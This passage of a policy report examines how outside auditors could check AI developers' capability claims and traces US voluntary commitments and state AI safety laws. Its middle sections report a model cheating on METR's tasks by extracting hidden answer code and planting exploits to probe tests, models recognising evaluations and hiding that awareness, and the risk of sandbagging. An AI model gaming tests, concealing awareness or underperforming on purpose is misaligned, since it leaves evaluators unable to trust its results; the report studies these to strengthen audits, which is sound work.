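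No Commerce official is among the named leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump also announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The force will work with industry, a job the center had held as the companies' main point of contact in government.

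Congress may press for more information in 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the technology industry's ties to the White House. Committees with subpoena power could ask for the framework and the center's unpublished assessments, and members could read classified parts in private.

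## How a capability evaluation can be audited

The center has published few assessments of particular models since June 2026, so buyers and legislators mostly have to rely on a developer's own account of what its model can do. An audit is a way to check that account. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft lists records that an auditor could read but does not explain how to carry out the audit.

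*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It defines an audit as one in which an outside party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper counts general-purpose AI as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available, and concentrates on models whose parameters the developer does not release.

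An auditor can check the developer's own tests or run different ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls the first a confirmatory assessment and the second a robustness assessment. Auditing most claims about dangerous capabilities requires some of each.

### One claim and the evidence for it

In this invented example, a company releases a chatbot and announces that "this model does not give novices serious help with a cyberattack". Its report gives two results. Working alone, the model solved 6 of 50 hacking puzzles (12%). The company also ran a one-day trial with 40 people who had no security training. Four of the 20 who used the model took over a test server, compared with two of the 20 who had only the internet.

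The auditor first checks that the threat profile and the test plan were written before the test. Suppose the profile describes a novice with three months to break into a small business. The puzzles are a poor match for this profile because no novice took part. A model that solves few puzzles could still teach a novice to run an existing attack tool. The trial is a better match, but a novice who fails on the first day might succeed in the second week.

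The auditor must also find out how the company defined "serious" before it saw the results. If nobody wrote the definition down, the auditor can't confirm the claim and should ask for a more exact one, such as that the model does not triple a novice's chance of taking over a poorly protected server. For this step, the auditor needs the planning documents, the participants' screening answers and an interview with whoever designed the trial, but no access to the model.

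### Broken test items

To judge the tasks, the auditor needs to see them along with the reference solutions, the grading software and transcripts of the model's attempts. Developers often keep these materials private, so the auditor may have to examine them on the company's premises.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro shows why auditing an evaluation is worthwhile. This popular benchmark asks a model to change the code of a real software project, then runs hidden tests on the result. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark. The best models' score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

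An automated filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to each task's code investigated these several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. It found four main faults:

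- tests that insist on details the instructions never mention, and so reject correct work;
- instructions that leave out something the tests require;
- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour;
- tests that check too little, and so accept incomplete work.

The first three faults mostly lower a model's score and the last raises it, so nobody can correct the total by subtraction. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be from about 72% to 100%.

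The 30% figure is uncertain too. The detailed reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That count leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, which may explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

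Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical chatbot finds that 15 of the 50 puzzles are impossible because the target server never starts. The model's score should then be 6 out of 35, or 17%, instead of 6 out of 50, or 12%. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this kind of fault makes the model look safer than it is, so the developer has little incentive to find it.

### Elicitation and cheating

A low score may also mean the company didn't try very hard. The auditor should ask for every prompt and tool the company tried, the computing budget, the number of refusals, and a record of how the score changed with more effort. It should then try to raise the score itself, which requires a version of the model without safeguards and, ideally, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If a better prompt raises the puzzle score from 6 to 15, the company's figure was only a lower bound.

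OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, and could read the raw reasoning (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored this behaviour:

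| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method of handling cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure gives no credit for tasks the model might have solved honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

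METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested. An auditor who relies on such evidence should say so in the report.

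For the hacking puzzles, the auditor should publish the score under each rule and say which rule the company chose before it saw the results. Discarding the cheating would be particularly bad in a cyber test, because a model that breaks into the grading software has shown some hacking skill even though it has not solved the puzzle.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with good tasks and a model without safeguards, an auditor may get misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misbehaviour, had this problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment either way without substantial further experiments, according to the statement quoted in gentic.news'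 *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

Models seem to be increasingly aware of when they are being tested. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 10–15% of the time in audits of its behaviour, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. More recently, Claude Mythos acted as though it knew it was in a test but did not mention this in its written reasoning. Auditors therefore can no longer detect this awareness reliably just by searching transcripts for such remarks.

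Apollo was looking for misbehaviour, but the main danger for a claim about capability is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. To detect this, an auditor could compare the model's work in the test with its work on similar requests from customers, which would require usage logs. The auditor could also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal calculations, which would require access to the parameters or nearly equivalent access.

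IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by people, standardising access for outside evaluators and strengthening safeguards after release. Stronger safeguards would help even if testers never solve the problem of evaluation awareness. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to hide them.

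### Checking the model and the logs

The company may have tested one version and released another. Developers adjust a model until its release and often afterwards, and a small change to the product can matter as much as a change to the model. If the company added a tool for running code to the chatbot a week after the trial, a novice could have it carry out steps that the participants had to do by hand.

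The auditor needs an identifier for the exact version tested, the settings and filters in use, and the company's record of later changes. A digital fingerprint of the parameter file would show whether two copies are identical, but the auditor has to see both copies or trust whoever computed the fingerprints. Brundage and colleagues also suggest developing statistical signatures of models, which would let an auditor compare patterns in the tested model's answers with patterns in the answers of the model customers use.

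An auditor can also use the logs to rescore or rerun the test. Rescoring means applying the grading rules to the saved transcripts and checking whether the result matches the published figure. It requires complete logs, including those of failed and abandoned runs, but not access to the model. Rerunning the test also requires the model, the test servers, the prompts and the original computing budget. The new result will differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would need an explanation.

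When there are too many transcripts to read, the auditor has to take a sample, and should choose it without the company's help. Suppose the company has 400 transcripts and the software graded 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who reads 30 at random has about a 20% chance of seeing none of the errors. Reading 60 reduces that chance to about 4%.

### Whether the conclusion follows

In the company's trial, four of 20 novices succeeded with the model and two of 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time. The company says the result supports its claim.

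The auditor should ask how much help the trial could have missed. If the model tripled a novice's chance of success from 10% to 30%, a trial with 20 people in each group would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The company would therefore have had a good chance of reporting no significant difference even if the model helped novices a great deal.

The auditor can't approve the claim on this evidence. It could confirm the narrower statement that a one-day trial of 40 novices found no clear difference but was too small to rule out a tripling of their success rate. To make the original claim, the company needs a larger and longer trial.

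### The four assurance levels

An auditor could spend anywhere from three weeks to several years on these checks. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers should rely on the result. In the table, "gray-box" access means a partial view of a model's inner workings, and "white-box" access means a full view, including the parameters. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

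| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box; samples of logs; staff interviews; records of incidents and decisions | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
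| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. It could run its own hacking tests and would probably notice if the chatbot wrote working exploits in response to ordinary prompts, but probably not if the company had run its novice trial twice and reported only the more favourable result. In the paper's example of a conclusion at this level, a three-week evaluation finds "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is much weaker than the invented company's claim, and it doesn't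 cover known attacks, which a novice could still use to do a lot of damage.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the audited model is the same as the released one. It might well discover the unreported trial. But it assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

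At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything the company does, so it could find a more capable version of the chatbot that the company uses internally or supplies to a single customer. The remaining danger is sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools.

AAL-4 is for situations where even that danger is unacceptable. Several independent teams would check one another's work, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing. The paper suggests that such audits could verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, but acknowledges that AAL-4 isn't feasible today.

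The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its nearly 50 authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from a larger market for such work. The recommendation still seems modest, because at AAL-1 nobody confirms that the company reported all of its results.

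### Conditions for a credible audit

The levels assume the auditor gets real access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power, prompt answers to their questions and permission to choose their own methods. In return, auditors would accept confidentiality rules and might have to use monitored laptops or work at the company's offices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

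The auditor should also look beyond the public chatbot, because an accurate audit of it alone could still give a misleading picture of the company. The public chatbot might be well guarded while a business partner uses a version with weaker filters. Thieves might also copy the parameters from a poorly protected server and run the model with no filters.

On independence, the authors' conditions include the following:

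- the lead auditor owns no shares in the company;
- payment does not depend on the findings;
- the audit firm does not sell the company other services, such as consulting;
- people who move between the company and the audit firm wait for a set period before working on its audits;
- the auditor discloses its financial ties.

Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that limit.

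The test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far current practice is from these conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. The two sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR said it had changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

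An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower status if one of them changed. The certificate for the invented chatbot would name its version, filters and tools, so the new code-running tool would trigger a review. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to trigger one.

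### A comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditing is one of the models for this scheme. Accountants routinely examine a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing those records. They check particular figures and the internal controls meant to keep those figures accurate. They distinguish honest mistakes from fraud, which takes much more work to detect.

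Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

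The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules and established ways to decide which errors are large enough to matter, while AI auditors have no agreed criteria as detailed as these. The center's draft guideline sets no pass marks, so an auditor would often have to judge a company by the company's own policy, even as more laws and pledges call for outside auditors.

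### When the test material is dangerous

Biological and cyber tests are harder to audit because the auditor has to handle dangerous material. The answer key to a biology test may explain how to fix a failed step in growing a virus, and a cyber test may contain a working exploit for software that people still use. An auditor can't check whether such items are sound without reading them, and few people have both the expertise to judge them and permission to see them.

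Assessors with security clearances can read the items, check the grading and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. This works if readers trust the assessors, but it makes the pool of auditors even smaller.

Auditors can also bring their own held-out tests, which the developer has never seen. The questions may still reach the developer's computers during a run, as with NIST's AITE platform, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. Canary data can detect such training only after it has compromised the test.

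Software could reduce the need for such promises. On 27 March 2026, the center announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for computing on data whose owners don't want to share it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) states that the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software, among other tools.

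In a capability evaluation, the developer could supply the model and the auditor could supply the questions, without either giving its material to the other. The test would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that shields data even from the machine's operator. The enclave would release only results that both sides had agreed to share. OpenMined has tried its PySyft software this way with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

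The method could make some of the auditor's other checks harder. If the enclave releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts to find a broken puzzle or a model that cheated. The two sides would have to let a trusted person read a sample, or agree on software that checks for these problems inside the enclave. The agreement is at an early stage, and the examples in NIST's announcement concern effects on work and productivity, with no mention of weapons.

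Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a simpler measure of computing or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Export controls on computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed. The government would probably review some models unnecessarily if it used a simpler measure.

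### Separating the standard-setter from the verifier

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the classified cyber threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on whether each model passes it, though the order's wording is less clear. The proposal objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

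The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, which are privately run but work mainly for the government, as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

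These centers have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This would deal with the conflict of interest that most worries Brundage and colleagues. The centers would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of that department. A center might hesitate to report that its sponsor's benchmark was badly made.

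The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centers already have defence contracts. Time may be the bigger problem, because if the assessor needed 20 of the 30 days the order allows, officials would have ten left to decide what to do.

Ten assessments a year at the AAL-1 estimate would cost $3–6 million, which is small for the Defense Department but equals 30–60% of the center's 2026 appropriation. The estimate is for audits by private firms, and classified work could cost more.

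The proposal would also have Commerce, through NIST, consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rural water company could then check whether it qualified for early access to a model, and a rejected applicant could cite the published criteria.

The Federation of American Scientists' companion proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose, which is an overstatement because the American and British government institutes also test models. But a clearinghouse could pay for audits of the many claims those institutes never test, including ones like the invented company's, and developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

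## Voluntary commitments and legal duties, 2023 to 2026

An auditor has to judge a developer against a promise, a guideline or a law. Since 2023, each has depended on the others. Companies promised to adopt standards that NIST had not yet written, and states later passed safety laws that leave companies to set the most important limits.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three months before the executive order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The first was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major public releases, and would draw on independent experts. They would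 give significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- what a model can do when it is connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- a model's ability to copy itself;
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

The companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures and to report the results of adversarial tests.

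The commitments do not specify a testing method, a minimum time or number of testers, what access outsiders need, or what result should stop a release. A company could keep the promise by hiring one outside virologist and then releasing the model whatever she found. These omissions are partly excusable because the commitments describe evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments also did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

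At first, the promise covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company releasing a model that only matched GPT-4 had no duty to test it. When eight more companies signed in September, the scope changed to models more powerful than the company's own best (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). The promise could then apply to new models from companies behind the leaders. It still did not cover a specialised model that was weaker overall but unusually good at a task such as designing proteins.

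The companies promised to join a forum to adopt shared standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or later standards on red-teaming. They intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go" in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most of the companies already did internal red-teaming. The main change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

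### The federal duty to report red-team results

The October 2023 order tried to make some of the voluntary commitments compulsory. It told Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, developers of potential dual-use models would report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until Commerce set other conditions, the duty applied to models above the order's provisional computing thresholds.

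A company could have ignored NIST's guidance in its own work but would have had to report its test results to the government in terms of that guidance. Officials could then have compared companies that tested in roughly the same way. The order set no passing result, so a developer with alarming results could still have released its model.

Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

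Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help the government keep pace with AI, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would require a company to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and another 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company planning a run of this size for September would have to report it by 15 April, long before there was a model to test.

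The proposal was less clear about tests done after training. A company with no large run under way or planned could just affirm this each quarter for seven quarters. The explanatory text suggests that it would also have to report changes to its earlier answers, which could include new red-team results, but this requirement isn't in the regulation itself. Leading developers nearly always have another run planned, so this gap would probably have mattered more for companies that trained only one large model.

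The proposed regulation also omitted the order's reference to NIST. It called for results from "relevant AI red-team testing" without specifying whose method a company should follow. NIST then had only a first draft of its guidance on misuse risk, which may explain the omission. BIS could have asked about NIST's methods in its questions, but the rule did not require it to. Without a common method, the results would have been hard for officials to compare.

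The burden would have been modest for such large companies. BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 of them and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so customers and outside researchers would not have seen them. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS also let company staff and third parties report voluntarily, which could have helped it learn about tests that a company had left out.

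Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the underlying order three months later. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished that November. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* still contained only the proposal. BIS had relied on powers that an older order delegated to Commerce under the Defense Production Act, so a later president could probably revive the reporting duty without a new law.

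### Seoul and the companies' own thresholds

In May 2024, while the federal duty was still in place, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Chinese, South Korean and Emirati firms as well as the main American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

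This promise is much more demanding than the July 2023 one because it connects a test to a decision. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outsider has to approve them. The commitments recommend that companies seek views from outsiders, including their home governments, and explain how they chose the thresholds.

Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" that require stronger precautions as models become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the High and Critical levels that the company later applied to GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". The three sets of levels don't correspond, so a model that OpenAI rates High has no equivalent under Google DeepMind's framework, and a buyer can't tell which of two companies has accepted more risk.

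Commerce could have helped by supplying common terms and a common method for setting thresholds. But the January 2025 draft on misuse dropped the earlier recommendation to set thresholds, so the federal guidance then recommended less than many of the companies had already promised in Seoul.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators drawn from their text and gave each company one point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They used only information available by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled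 the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple had the lowest, 13%, although it had signed a year after the first group. The scores for red-teaming and related reporting were worse than the overall average:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
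| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 |
| Reporting adversarial tests | 5 |

The first three indicators make up the red-teaming commitment. Companies earned 17 of the 48 available points for it, or about 35%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met all three.

The scoring was strict. Amazon described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but lost the point for coverage because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. It is debatable whether an image generator needs a test for self-replication. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the broader problem and recommended fitting future commitments to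 a company's role in the supply chain.

A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Wang and colleagues noted that companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. That is too generous to companies on red-teaming, because the July 2023 text says they will disclose their red-teaming procedures in transparency reports. A company that tested a covered model in secret therefore kept only part of its red-teaming commitment.

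Companies scored worst on protecting their models' parameters, with an average that the study gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The three points that Palantir receives in the detailed scores account for the whole difference, although the text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points. Silence is easiest to defend on this commitment, because publishing a full security plan could help thieves.

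The study can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but the original seven may already have been more careful before they signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after signing to explain what they had changed.

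Commerce's work made two of the promises easier to keep. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the center's consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with it on testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the center. Consortium membership is weak evidence of safer models, but the agreements gave government testers direct access to the two companies' models.

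### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been one of the clearest examples of a company promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on risk reports.

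One reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from less careful companies, and the pause may do little to reduce the danger. But the new condition makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. It also fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds, since that promise has no exception for close competition.

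Anthropic could make the change because it had written the policy itself. Customers and governments may have relied on the earlier pledge, but Anthropic did not need their agreement to revise it. A company can drop a voluntary commitment just when keeping it becomes most expensive, so past compliance under easy conditions is limited evidence that the company will comply under harder ones.

### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

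In September 2026, the companies, which had already promised to test their models, began promising to let others check their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was to place third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

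An embedded evaluator could see much more than one who gets a finished model for a few weeks. They could watch a company choose which tests to run, notice results left out of the published report, and ask engineers about them the same day. They could also become too close to the people they were checking. How useful they are will depend on who pays them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. OpenAI, for example, had a legal right to block some of the conclusions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

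On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risk. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*.

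The promise of an outside auditor fills a gap that the Associated Press noticed in the 2023 commitments. But without pass marks from Commerce, auditors will most likely check only whether a company follows its own framework, which would not show that the company's limits are safe.

The accord also has fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories. xAI is a new signatory.

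### California and New York

While federal policy stayed voluntary, states began to turn parts of these promises into law. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had moved away from telling companies how to operate and relied on disclosure to achieve similar goals.

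The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Biden's revoked order used the same computing threshold. A start-up with an equally capable model but revenue of $100 million would not have the heaviest duties. Some other requirements apply to all frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

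A large developer must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes catastrophic risk as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on a new model's capabilities before releasing it. Developers can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

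These duties closely resemble the Seoul commitments and have the same weakness. The law defines catastrophic harm, but the developer decides which test result indicates that its model could cause such harm. A developer could say that a model is too dangerous to release if it completes half of a simulated cyber attack, or only if it completes all of it.

SB 53 refers to federal guidance only in general terms. The legislative digest on CalMatters states that the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". That clause does not name NIST. The California Governor's Office (2025) describes it as a duty to explain how the company "has incorporated" such standards, and Brookings says frameworks must show alignment with them. The digest's wording is weaker, and a company might satisfy it by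 explaining that it had read NIST's draft on misuse and preferred its own method. It could also argue that an unfinished draft isn't a national standard.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later amended to resemble California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as having the same basic structure as SB 53, so it probably treats outside standards similarly.

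Two other California bills dealt with the people who would check developers' claims. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would have encouraged certification without requiring it, but a lenient certifier could have protected a careless developer. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and created a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had led to compulsory audits of frontier developers in California by July 2026, when lawyers were comparing the state's law with a new one in Illinois.

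### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
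|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

The audit applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access to the company, record-keeping and publishing results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a broader move from transparency to verification.

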